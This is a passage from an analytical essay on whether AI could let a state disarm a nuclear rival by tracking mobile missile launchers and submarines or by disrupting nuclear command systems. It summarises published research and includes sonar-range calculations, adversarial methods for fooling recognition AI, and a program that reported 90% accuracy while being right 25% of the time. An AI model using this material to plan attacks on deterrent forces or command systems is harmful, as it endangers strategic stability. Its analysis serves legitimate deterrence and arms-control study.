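Drones can watch one place continuously if they can get there. During the 1980s the United States tried to build a stealthy high-altitude drone that would follow Soviet launchers in real time, but it cancelled the project when the Cold War ended. Long and Green regard the RQ-170, a stealth drone that became publicly known in 2009, as its descendant. The RQ-170 flew undetected over Iran and Pakistan, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. Long and Green suggest that careful routing might get such a drone into western or even central China. Fetter and Sankaran are more doubtful about aircraft in general, because aircraft cannot operate over a rival's territory in peacetime and are vulnerable to its air defences in war. Their doubt seems reasonable, since Russia and China have much better air defences than the countries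 where the RQ-170 is known to have flown.

An attacker could also hide sensors near the roads. Modern sensors, some small enough to pass for rocks, detect the sound, vibration, heat or magnetism of passing vehicles and report to a satellite in short bursts. Agents might also attach tracking devices to the launchers. Long and Green say that nobody outside government knows how feasible this would be.

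Radio signals may reveal more than images do. A mobile missile usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a security vehicle and a support vehicle with a field kitchen, and their crews may need to talk to each other by radio. Satellites that pick up the same transmission can work out roughly where it came from, but one US Navy system is reportedly accurate only to within several kilometres. If the position is wrong by up to 3 km, a warhead with a 5 km destructive radius has to arrive within 3 minutes instead of 7.5. Decoding the messages can give a much more precise position. For example, if a crew reports that it has reached a numbered site that analysts have already located, the message reveals exactly where the crew is.

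Bracken expects the breakthrough in finding mobile missiles to come from combining reports from drones, satellites, hacked computers, security cameras and informers, rather than from any single sensor. AI would direct the sensors and combine the reports. He also expects fast progress because most of the technology comes from commercial companies. But AI would still depend on the satellites, drones and informers for data.

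### Recognising launchers and keeping track of them

A system for recognising missile launchers must reject almost every other vehicle in the country. Suppose it examines 300,000 heavy trucks and 132 launchers. If it recognises 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the trucks, it produces about 131 correct detections and 3,000 false ones. If it wrongly flags only one truck in 10,000, there are still 30 false targets, and attacking each with 16 warheads would waste 480. Looking at each vehicle more times would remove many of these errors, but not those caused by trucks that resemble launchers from every angle.

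Recognition systems can also report a higher accuracy than they achieve. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on data from a sensor pointed at a single missile from an oblique angle. When tested on data from a sensor pointed almost straight down at several missiles, the program was correct about 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. The results became public in 2021, so they reveal little about the accuracy of current models, but they show why a government should test such a system under conditions that its developers did not choose.

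An attacker must then keep track of each launcher as one satellite passes out of view and another arrives. If this handover happens every ten minutes, there are 144 a day. A system that picks the right vehicle 99% of the time at each handover has only a 23% chance of still following the right one a day later. At 99.9%, the chance is 87%. These figures assume that a lost launcher stays lost, though a good system might find it again by its escorts or habits. Even so, 87% per launcher is far too low for a disarming strike against more than a hundred of them. Better AI could raise it considerably, since matching vehicles across images and signals is a data analysis problem. Following a launcher through a tunnel with several exits is harder, because the attacker cannot observe it until it comes out. But the entrances are fixed, so the attacker can map them and try to seal them.

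### Earlier hunts for mobile missiles

The best-known attempt to find mobile missiles failed. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers, which carried shorter-range missiles, without confirming that it had destroyed any. Analysts often cite this as evidence that China's launchers would survive too.

Long and Green think the hunt for Iraq's Scuds is a misleading guide to how well the US could find a nuclear rival's mobile missiles. US intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war, but it would study a nuclear rival for years. Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which gave the Americans little to intercept. Aircraft with conventional bombs needed a precise location, whereas a nuclear warhead can miss by kilometres and still destroy a launcher. The Soviet SS-25, a mobile intercontinental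 missile, weighed more than 100 tons, over twice as much as a Scud, and could use only certain roads. Pilots also took fewer risks against inaccurate conventional missiles than they would have taken against missiles aimed at American cities.

Iraq's use of landlines is the weakest of these points, because a nuclear power could also use them. Long and Green reply that landlines would slow orders, tie crews to fixed connection points and leave them isolated if the network were destroyed. A country that cared more about survival than speed might accept these drawbacks. The other differences are convincing, and together they make the Scud hunt a poor guide to how a nuclear power's launchers would fare.

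Long and Green also describe a large American effort to track Soviet mobile missiles. A 1985 presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack them. The goal was to destroy at least 50–75% of the force, according to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency. Censors removed the history's two pages on the agency's contribution. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that the United States had located Soviet rail-mobile missiles in the 1980s by intercepting their coded radio signals.

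This is good evidence that the US government took the task seriously, and moderate evidence that it had some success. It does not show that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union, and the Cold War programme aimed only at damage limitation. An attack that destroyed 75% of Russia's present 198 mobile launchers would leave about 50.

Lieber and Press cite improvements since 1991 in radar satellites, drones, ground sensors, signals interception and data processing, but they accept that finding mobile missiles remains a major challenge. The silo estimates support their argument about accuracy better than any public evidence supports their argument about concealment, because a missile's accuracy is easier to measure than the chance of finding a hidden target.

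### Decoys, disguise and Geist's argument

The defender can make launchers harder to recognise or make other things look like launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launch vehicle looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that even with the sharpest satellite images, nobody could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. They also think it would be fairly cheap to deploy hundreds of fake transmitters for every real one and use generative AI to produce convincing messages for them.

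Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and changes that fool one network often fool others built independently. A defender can therefore train a substitute model, find changes that fool it, and try them on the attacker's system without ever seeing that system. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 proposed protections against such attacks. According to Fetter and Sankaran, neither side has a method that always works. But an attacker that encountered a new trick during a nuclear first strike would have no time to adapt. In 1991 the US Patriot missile defence system failed at first because incoming Iraqi missiles broke up and produced unexpected debris, and it needed eleven software changes before it worked.

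Armed forces already practise this kind of deception. Singer and Graham's *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (2025) reports that China's military is teaching troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that AI misidentifies them, and to feed false data to an opponent's systems. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Maurin recalls making a fake radio call from a command post near the front in Ukraine because he knew Russian forces were listening. AI could produce thousands of varied calls like this. Generative AI can also create false radar, sound and heat signatures, according to Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026).

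Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help those who hide more than those who search. In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, he and Marjory Blumenthal proposed "fog of war machines", automated systems that plan deception. Software that detects fakes has to learn from genuine examples, so a defender can undermine it by adding signs of fakery to its real radio traffic, making real and false signals look alike. In his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist argues that deception is cheap and can defeat even a very intelligent opponent.

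RAND developed the idea further in a January 2026 report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026). One of the four competitions is between hiding and finding. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes hypothetical software that coordinates physical and electronic decoys, moves forces while no satellite is overhead, generates radio traffic and sometimes reveals real units to add to the confusion. The report also argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, and that even a superintelligent system could not analyse information it did not have.

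The point about missing information is stronger than the one about computation. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and computers often find good approximate answers to problems of this kind. But if two vehicles produce identical data, an AI cannot tell from that data which one carries the missile, however capable it is.

Decoys help more when each target requires more warheads. If China had nine perfect decoys for each of its 132 mobile intercontinental launchers, an attacker would face 1,320 targets. At one warhead per target, the United States could cover them all with its deployed force and have 450 warheads left. At four per target, as in the single-road case above, it would need 5,280, more than its entire stockpile. Decoys and movement therefore make each other more effective, and an attacker that could overcome only one of them would gain much less than it expected.

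A perfect decoy is also hard to make. It would have to match a launcher's shape, heat, weight and radio signals, travel with convincing escorts and behave plausibly for months, because an attacker would study the force in peacetime. AI might detect, for example, that a supposed launcher never met a fuel tanker. Geist's argument is still probably right for a disarming strike, which a few well-hidden launchers could defeat, but it is less persuasive for damage limitation.

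Defenders can also make launchers harder to detect by jamming radar satellites, coating the launchers in radar-absorbing material, or using landlines and lasers instead of radio. Shooting down satellites would have worked well against a handful of large ones, but would work less well against hundreds of small ones that the attacker can quickly replace. It would also alert the attacker that the defender expected war.

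### Launchers in peacetime and in a crisis

An attacker has to search for mobile launchers only when they are on the move. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker striking without warning would know where they were. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI could still locate most of them after they dispersed, although countermeasures might prevent this. An attack is therefore most likely to succeed in peacetime, when a state has the least reason to launch one.

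China has long lived with the risk of losing most of its nuclear force in a surprise attack. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled Soviet strikes on China in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in any of those years. Wu concludes that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence. He also explains, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, that China relied on its rivals being unsure they could destroy its entire force, and that this uncertainty had to be high enough to deter them. A tracking system could therefore weaken China's deterrent by making American leaders more confident of success, even if it found few additional launchers.

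Another Chinese analyst, Li Bin, studied whether American space radar could continuously follow China's mobile missiles and judged its chances uncertain at best. Long and Green object that he left out intercepted signals, ground sensors and stealthy drones. Their objection is fair if his study is used to show that launchers are safe from every method, but it does not affect his conclusion about radar. China also has many more launchers now than in the years Wu modelled. Bracken suggested in 2020 that China's planned build-up might partly be a response to AI-directed searches.

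Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable country should be able to counter persistent tracking with camouflage, concealment and deception, but they are unsure whether governments will trust these measures enough to do without more weapons. They also warn that if satellites could reliably detect launchers preparing to leave their garrisons, a government that expected war might feel it had to strike before the launchers got away. AI could become able to detect these preparations long before it could track a hundred launchers through forests and tunnels, because the garrisons are few and their locations are known.

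Such a warning could easily be false. If a monitoring system had a 1% chance each day of mistaking an exercise or routine maintenance for the start of a dispersal, it would raise about four false alarms a year. Developers could test it on ordinary exercises but not on a full dispersal. According to Bracken, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so a model would have no real examples to learn from.

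## Finding ballistic missile submarines

A satellite can photograph a mobile launcher on a road, but not a submarine a hundred metres underwater. Seawater absorbs radar waves within centimetres, and even blue-green light, which travels furthest, fades within a few hundred metres. Sound carries much further, so shipyards isolate a submarine's machinery from its hull and design its propeller to run quietly. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines have long been so hard to detect that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

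Ballistic missile submarines also have large areas of ocean to patrol. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that American submarines could patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within range of targets in Russia. Stefanick puts their actual patrol areas in the tens of millions of square kilometres. Russia and China keep their submarines closer to home, in areas he estimates at about 3 million square kilometres for each country.

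### What the attacker has to achieve

As with mobile launchers, the attacker has several tasks. It must detect something other than background noise, identify it as a missile submarine rather than a decoy or an attack submarine (one that hunts ships and other submarines), locate it precisely enough to aim at, and track it until a weapon arrives.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but often not its distance, so a pursuer has to manoeuvre and compare directions to work out the distance. According to Stefanick, this is unreliable over long periods unless the pursuer can stay quiet while moving faster than its target. American attack submarines had this advantage over Soviet submarines during the Cold War, but he thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it against Russia or China.

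A disarming strike requires completing all four tasks for every submarine at sea at the same moment. Asia Times reports Chinese articles claiming that a network of sensors that learns continuously could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Even if that were true, an attacker facing ten submarines would have only a 60% chance of destroying them all, assuming each submarine's fate were independent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, doubt the claim, noting that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound.

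A submarine trying to stay quiet moves slowly, which gives the attacker an advantage it lacks against mobile launchers. Pimpale writes that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern submarine within about 3.6 km. At 10 km/h, a submarine could travel 5 km in half an hour, and about two such weapons would cover the area it could have reached. After an hour the attacker would need eight, and after four hours about 120. The attacker therefore needs its weapons to arrive within about an hour of locating the submarine.

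### The passive sonar equation

Engineers work out whether a sonar can detect a submarine by adding and subtracting decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 3 decibels (dB) doubles the power of a sound and 10 dB multiplies it by ten. In words:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

or, in symbols:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT.

The source level is how loud the submarine is, and the transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on the way to the sonar. The noise level is how loud the ocean is around the sonar. The array gain is the improvement from combining many hydrophones (underwater microphones) to reject noise from other directions. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports it. Detection is likely when the signal excess is above zero.

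If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the transmission loss in decibels is 20 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance in metres. If the source level is 120 dB, the noise level 70 dB, the array gain 15 dB and the detection threshold 5 dB, the signal can lose 60 dB and still be detected, which gives a range of 1,000 metres.

| Improvement in the sonar | Range multiplied by | Range in this example |
|---|---|---|
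| 3 dB | 1.4 | 1.4 km |
| 6 dB | 2 | 2 km |
| 10 dB | 3.2 | 3.2 km |
| 20 dB | 10 | 10 km |

Better processing can raise the array gain or lower the detection threshold. Without it, a navy can gain 3 dB by doubling the number of hydrophones or, for steady background noise, by listening about four times as long. Both methods are limited because long arrays are hard to tow and the submarine keeps moving, so software that achieved the same gain would be valuable. But a 6 dB gain from better processing only restores the range a navy loses when its rival makes a submarine 6 dB quieter.

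The ocean often matters more than either. Stefanick cites measurements showing that noise in the Barents Sea, north of Russia, has risen by about 10 dB a decade as shipping has grown. A 10 dB rise is enough to cut this range by a factor of three. East of the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that warming water is reducing detection ranges in most areas. In shallow water, sound can also weaken more slowly with distance than the formula assumes, which extends the range, although absorption by the seabed offsets some of the gain.

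Stefanick reports a Chinese naval study that modelled how far away American sonars could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. The study estimated that a long array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km, depending on conditions and the method of analysis. An array towed behind a ship would detect one at only 1 to 6 km.

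### Detections and false alarms

Any detector has to trade missed submarines against false alarms. Suppose a sonar's readings vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a submarine at some distance adds 3 on average. If the software raises an alarm at any reading above 3, it catches the submarine half the time. But at a million readings an hour, it also raises about 1,350 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts these to about one every three and a half hours, but the software catches the submarine only 2% of the time.

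A 3 dB improvement doubles the submarine's contribution from 3 to 6 and raises detection at the stricter threshold to 84%, with no additional false alarms. A modest gain can therefore make a submarine just beyond the old detection range much easier to detect, though it would barely help find one three times as far away.

False alarms also make tracking harder. A tracking program connects successive detections into a path and can build a convincing path out of noise. Stefanick notes that beyond a certain density of false alarms, which varies by system, a tracking program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power. More capable AI would not remove this limit unless it could also obtain cleaner data.

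### Four technologies that might make the oceans transparent

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI applied to passive sonar signals, and finds that only the AI can improve detection. He calls this advance evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

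**Quantum sensors.** A steel submarine distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and quantum devices can measure extremely small magnetic changes. But the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Fetter and Sankaran give a range of a few hundred metres for conventional sensors against a submarine with reduced magnetism, a few kilometres for a very sensitive quantum device, and perhaps 10 km at the theoretical limit. Natural changes in the Earth's field are many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest signals such a device could measure in a laboratory. A defender could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine.

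These sensors would be more useful where the attacker already knows roughly where to look. Fetter and Sankaran think an array could detect very quiet submarines in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. They also think magnetic sensors might help to follow a submarine after another system has found it. Gravity sensors would be harder to fool, but their range is a few hundred metres at best.

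**Space-based sensors.** A moving submarine disturbs the water above it, and radar satellites can sometimes detect the effect on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran write that a fast, shallow submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 cm, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point its most detailed imaging mode. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves, but it still leaves turbulence and slightly warmer water behind it. Pimpale considers these wakes a highly promising way to find submarines, because detecting them depends mostly on signal processing and a better understanding of the ocean, and AI could speed up both. Stefanick expects research on wakes to continue but finds no evidence that radar satellites could reliably detect a slow, deep submarine without many false alarms.

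Lidar detects submarines by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and it works whatever the submarine's speed. Pimpale puts its current depth limit at 200 metres and says that China is trying to reach 500. Stefanick calculates that a satellite in low orbit would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times while passing overhead. At one joule per pulse, the laser would need an average power of two kilowatts. Any other object about 10 metres across would cause a false detection, and clouds block the beam.

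Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. That would help against one or two submarines, but much less against a whole fleet. If the sky above each submarine is clear 35% of the time, independently of the others, five submarines will all be visible on about one day in 190, and ten on about one day in a century. Submarines that patrol the same sea share the same weather, so an attacker would wait less time for a fleet in one small area than for one spread across two oceans.

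Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the most powerful low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 km. The sound has to travel out and back, so doubling the range takes 12 dB more signal instead of the 6 dB needed for one-way travel. The submarine can also detect the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives it time to leave.

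A newer possibility is to listen through ordinary undersea internet cables. According to an article from City St George's, University of London, equipment attached to a cable can measure tiny strains in its optical fibres and could in principle turn a cable across an ocean into one huge microphone. This would give a navy many more listening points without the need to lay new arrays. A submarine's sound would still have to stand out from the noise at the cable, and the submarine's navy could choose patrol routes that avoid cables whose positions it knows.

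**AI applied to passive sonar.** Stefanick broadly agrees with Sanchez about the value of AI for passive sonar. He finds that neural networks with enough training data can classify sounds better than older methods, and that the most successful systems combine them with the physics of the ocean. But their performance still falls when the signal is weak compared with the noise, and nobody has thoroughly tested how well they perform as conditions change from place to place. Training data is also easier to collect in a navy's own waters, where it can record continuously and knows which vessels are present.

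*Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study that looks ahead to the 2050s, is much less confident that submarines can stay hidden. Its subtitle says the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". It may differ from Sanchez partly because it looks further ahead and considers broad areas of future science instead of particular current technologies. For sensors that exist or are in development, Sanchez's conclusion fits the physics better, because a magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance no matter what software analyses it.

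### Open oceans and bastions

The United States sends its missile submarines into the Atlantic and Pacific mostly without escorts, relying on their quietness and the size of the oceans. Stefanick expects this to work for at least 20 more years.

Russia and China cannot rely on distance in the same way, because their submarines are easier to detect and their ports are close to American allies. Instead, they keep their submarines in bastions, which are coastal areas that a navy can defend with aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines. Russia's bastions are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. China's are probably in the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and parts of the East China Sea.

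Stefanick calculates how long an American search of one country's bastions would take, using assumptions that favour the searcher. Five missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the United States knows the boundaries. Two attack submarines search each area at 10 km/h. They detect every missile submarine within 10 km, never raise a false alarm and meet no resistance. If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they move, they may enter water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of finding any given one reaches 95% only after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after about 180 days.

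In his model, the attacker would have to search about 55 times as fast to have a 99% chance of finding all five within a week. Achieving this through better sonar alone would mean extending its range from 10 km to about 550 km. That requires a gain of 35 dB, enough to detect signals roughly 3,000 times weaker than before. To reach the 79% break-even from the earlier example of a severe crisis, the attacker would still have to search 28 times as fast, which requires 29 dB, enough to detect signals roughly 750 times weaker. An evolutionary improvement of a few decibels would fall far short of both.

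The attacker could use more searchers instead, but it would need about 550 attack submarines to search 55 times as fast, and the US Navy had 50 in 2022. The attacker could also follow each missile submarine from port. Stefanick considers this the most plausible approach, although it would occupy much of the attack submarine fleet throughout the crisis.

The defender also searches for the intruders hunting its missile submarines. Stefanick applies a result from probability theory to this situation. If both sides search at random, the chance that the defender detects first is its detection rate divided by the sum of both rates. A defender that finds intruders three times as fast as they find its missile submarines will therefore detect first 75% of the time. In five independent hunts, the attacker would have about a one in 1,000 chance of detecting first every time.

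Stefanick thinks that new technology will protect submarines more than it threatens them, mainly because the defender has the advantage in its own waters. It can lay sensors on its own seabed, connect them to the shore by cable, replace them easily and use active sonar without worrying about giving itself away. An attacker has to bring its equipment across an ocean and keep it hidden. A missile submarine can also lead a pursuer past friendly sensors, a tactic known as delousing. In 2017, Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

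Decoys slow the search further. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel more than 1,400 km. In shallow water, sound loses many of its distinguishing features over long distances, so even a recording of a real submarine could be convincing. Generative AI could make decoys more varied, but Stefanick expects only a modest improvement because simple recordings already work well.

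### The case that submarines could become vulnerable

Pimpale accepts that no single sensor would be decisive and that several have hard physical limits, but he argues that an attacker could combine them. Radar and lidar satellites would find likely locations, drones would investigate them, and software would compare the findings with sonar and magnetic data. If AI could greatly speed up the design and production of these systems, he thinks a country could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years. Its rival would need five to seven years at best to build new submarines.

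Fetter and Sankaran also think underwater drones with quantum sensors and machine learning could conceivably improve American tracking of submarines significantly. They mention several US research programmes, including one that tested small drones that land on the sea, listen with sonar and fly on to follow a submarine. But they stress that nobody has shown these systems would work in real operations, and they reject the idea that magnetic sensors could search whole oceans.

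Pimpale and Stefanick disagree mainly about whether both sides will advance at similar speeds. Stefanick expects sensors and data processing to improve in parallel in the United States, Russia and China, so the defender can use each new technology near home before the attacker can use it far away. Pimpale thinks AI could put one country many years ahead. Stefanick also evaluates AI mainly as a way to process sonar data and create decoys, and says little about AI that speeds up sensor research. If AI did speed up that research, his 20-year forecast could become out of date much sooner.

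Even so, Pimpale's comparison of two to four years with five to seven is too favourable to the attacker, because a defender can respond without building new submarines. It can order existing ones to move more slowly, dive deeper or stay under ice, and it can deploy decoys and jammers. It would also probably notice hundreds of new satellites. Pimpale suggests that a country could hide the project by adding radar to communications satellites such as Starlink, but doubts it could keep the secret for long.

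Pimpale is also hopeful about detecting neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that no navy could block, because they pass through seawater, steel and the Earth. But they pass through detectors almost as easily, so detectors are usually very large. Japan's Super-Kamiokande uses 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale points to a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos using a target of only 3 kg, and to a speculative quantum effect that might make detectors far smaller. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether the effect is physically possible. If AI-assisted physics made it work, most of the countermeasures to sonar, radar and lidar would be useless against the new detectors.

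### The threshold for each fleet

The number of sensors needed to watch an area falls with the square of their range. The table shows how many fixed sensors would cover each patrol area once, before adding about a fifth for overlaps. The middle column uses Stefanick's rough estimate that American patrol areas are ten times the size of the bastions, and the last uses Fetter and Sankaran's maximum area.

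| Detection range | Russian or Chinese bastions (3 million km²) | US patrol areas (30 million km²) | Maximum US area (300 million km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 950,000 | 9.5 million | 95 million |
| 5 km | 38,000 | 380,000 | 3.8 million |
| 10 km | 9,500 | 95,000 | 950,000 |
| 50 km | 380 | 3,800 | 38,000 |

Moving sensors reduce these numbers but leave each spot unwatched between scans. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning the maximum American area once a day with a 5 km sensor would take 10,000 drone aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones operating continuously, which they compare with the number of airliners in flight and ships at sea at any moment. But a submarine moving at 10 km/h could travel 240 km between daily scans. Hourly scans would take about 250,000 aircraft for the maximum area, 25,000 for the area Stefanick estimated and 2,500 for one country's bastions.

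The threshold for finding the American fleet by searching would therefore be a network of several thousand sensors, each able to reliably detect a slow, deep submarine from at least 50 km, or a satellite system with the same coverage. The most promising alternative is to follow each submarine as it leaves one of the two American bases. This would require far fewer vehicles, but they would need much greater endurance. According to a Chinese study that Stefanick cites, a large underwater drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, or for about twelve and a half days. Following one submarine on a ten-week patrol would take six such drones in succession. If each of the five handovers had a 99% chance of working, the attacker would have a 95% chance of still following one submarine at the end of its patrol, but only about a 60% chance of still following all ten if it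 were tracking ten.

Keeping replacement drones close enough is also difficult. Stefanick assumes drones could signal to each other over 10 km and finds that a relay across 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 of them. A small nuclear reactor would remove the need for most handovers, but he thinks a reactor-powered drone quiet enough for the task would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine. The threshold for trailing is thus a drone that can stay quiet for months, can match the submarine's speed, and is cheap enough for a navy to buy dozens.

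A few hundred sensors with a 50 km range would be enough to find the ballistic missile submarines in the Russian and Chinese fleets, and a navy could afford that many. The attacker's main problem would be keeping the sensors working in waters that the defender patrols. Better AI could help drones navigate shallow water and avoid patrols, but the drones would still have to report what they found, and their signals could reveal them to the defender.

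China's fleet is probably the easiest of the three to threaten, because it has only six missile submarines and they are reputed to be noisier than Russia's. Much of the Yellow Sea is also too shallow for a submarine to dive below lidar's present depth limit, although cloud and murky water would often block the beam. Even so, a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun. China's position is also improving. *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz's 2026 testimony to a US congressional commission, describes the country's build-up as arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

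Russia has more ballistic missile submarines than China, and its newer ones may be nearly as quiet as American ones. It divides them between the Arctic and the Pacific, and some can hide under ice, where radar and lidar satellites cannot detect them. Even if an attacker found either country's submarines, that country would still have its mobile launchers, a fallback the United States lacks.

Pimpale argues that an attacker might not need to find every submarine if its missile defences could stop the rest of the retaliation. Those defences would have to cope with a full load of missiles from any submarine the attacker missed.

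## Disrupting command and intercepting the missiles that survive

An attacker that misses a few submarines or launchers can still hope to escape retaliation by keeping the order to fire from reaching them or by shooting down the missiles they launch.

### From warning to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a government learns of an attack and orders a response. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions that US NC3 must perform: managing the forces, planning, monitoring events, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.

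A launch on warning follows a fixed sequence. Satellites and radars detect and report the attack. Leaders judge whether the report is true and who is attacking, then choose a response. The authorisation goes to the crews, who launch the missiles, and the missiles must fly clear of their bases before the incoming warheads explode. Pimpale points out that a long enough delay at any of these steps would let the attacker destroy the silos with the missiles still inside.

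Most of the steps depend on software, much of it old, and AI is good at finding software flaws, for which Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence. He thinks an attacker probably couldn't take over a warning system outright, but might use such flaws to slow the system down or make its operators doubt it. An attacker could also try to mislead the people involved. Shanahan warns of fabricated recordings of political and military leaders, and of disinformation designed to distort the signs that analysts watch for. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which stress and time pressure could make more dangerous.

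AI already plays some part in warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes an American system called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for the officers who watch for attacks on North America. This helps them assess threats faster, but it also means one corrupted input could affect the whole picture. Shanahan wrote in the same month that there was no evidence of any nuclear state planning to put AI directly into NC3. The two accounts seem to differ mainly in what they count as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs that have been used in early warning for decades. US policy keeps a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

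How much disruption the attacker needs depends on the weapon. Delaying a launch order by ten minutes could be enough to stop a missile in a silo, because a warhead may be about to hit it. The same delay hardly matters to a submarine at sea, whose crew can wait for hours or days. To keep a submarine from firing, the attacker would have to block the order until it had found and sunk the submarine.

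### Why cutting off the forces is difficult

Many NC3 systems are not connected to the internet. The Stuxnet virus showed that malicious software can still reach isolated machines, but an intruder has to explore them without being noticed. If the defender notices, it can repair the flaw and put its forces on alert.

Orders can also travel by several routes, including satellites, various kinds of radio and buried cables. If an attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each of five independent routes, it has a 59% chance of blocking them all. With ten routes, the chance falls to 35%. AI would help the attacker most by finding a flaw that all the routes share, because exploiting it once would block them all. Pimpale thinks an attacker could plausibly delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers, but that silos would be much harder to cut off if the defender had laid plenty of cables, which are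 cheap. Submarines and mobile launchers are also the weapons that can most safely wait for orders.

Killing the leadership would not necessarily prevent retaliation either. Russia's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, reportedly passes launch authority to officers in a bunker if they lose contact with the government. Past American presidents delegated some of their nuclear authority to military officers, though the details remain secret. Pimpale guesses in one place that such a transfer would take 5 to 15 minutes and in another that it would probably take more than 30, which shows how little outsiders know. An attack on the leadership could also kill the only people able to surrender.

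Some retaliation needs no new order. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Pimpale thinks other countries probably have procedures for submarines that lose contact, although following them might take time.

The attacker could not be sure in advance that its disruption would work. Testing its access might alert the defender, and a routine software update could close off that access the day before the attack. The defender might also have already detected the intrusion and be feeding the attacker false results. Better AI could find more ways in, but the attacker still would not know how officers would behave once their screens went blank. Disrupting command could improve an attacker's odds against silos, but it would be a poor substitute for finding the submarines.

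### Launch on warning as an obstacle and a danger

If launch on warning works, the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. It is uncertain whether the United States, Russia or China would do it. A 1981 Reagan administration directive said the United States would not rely on irrevocable launches on warning, and a White House official said in 1997 that American policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows Russia to use nuclear weapons when it has reliable information that a massive attack has begun and crossed its border. A Chinese military document says China can launch once it has confirmed an enemy launch, before the warheads arrive.

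Even an uncertain policy restricts an attacker. If there is a 10% chance that the rival will launch in time, the attacker's chance of disarming it cannot exceed 90%. That is below the earlier break-even of 99% for calm conditions but above the 79% for a severe crisis.

The attacker can shorten the defender's warning time by firing from submarines near the coast. Pimpale estimates that such missiles would reach even targets deep inland in about ten minutes, and Lieber and Press doubted that Russian leaders could understand an attack and respond in less than 15 minutes. But the attacker would have to bring many submarines close undetected. Pimpale calls this part of a first strike the least dependent on AI, since it relies mostly on existing weapons.

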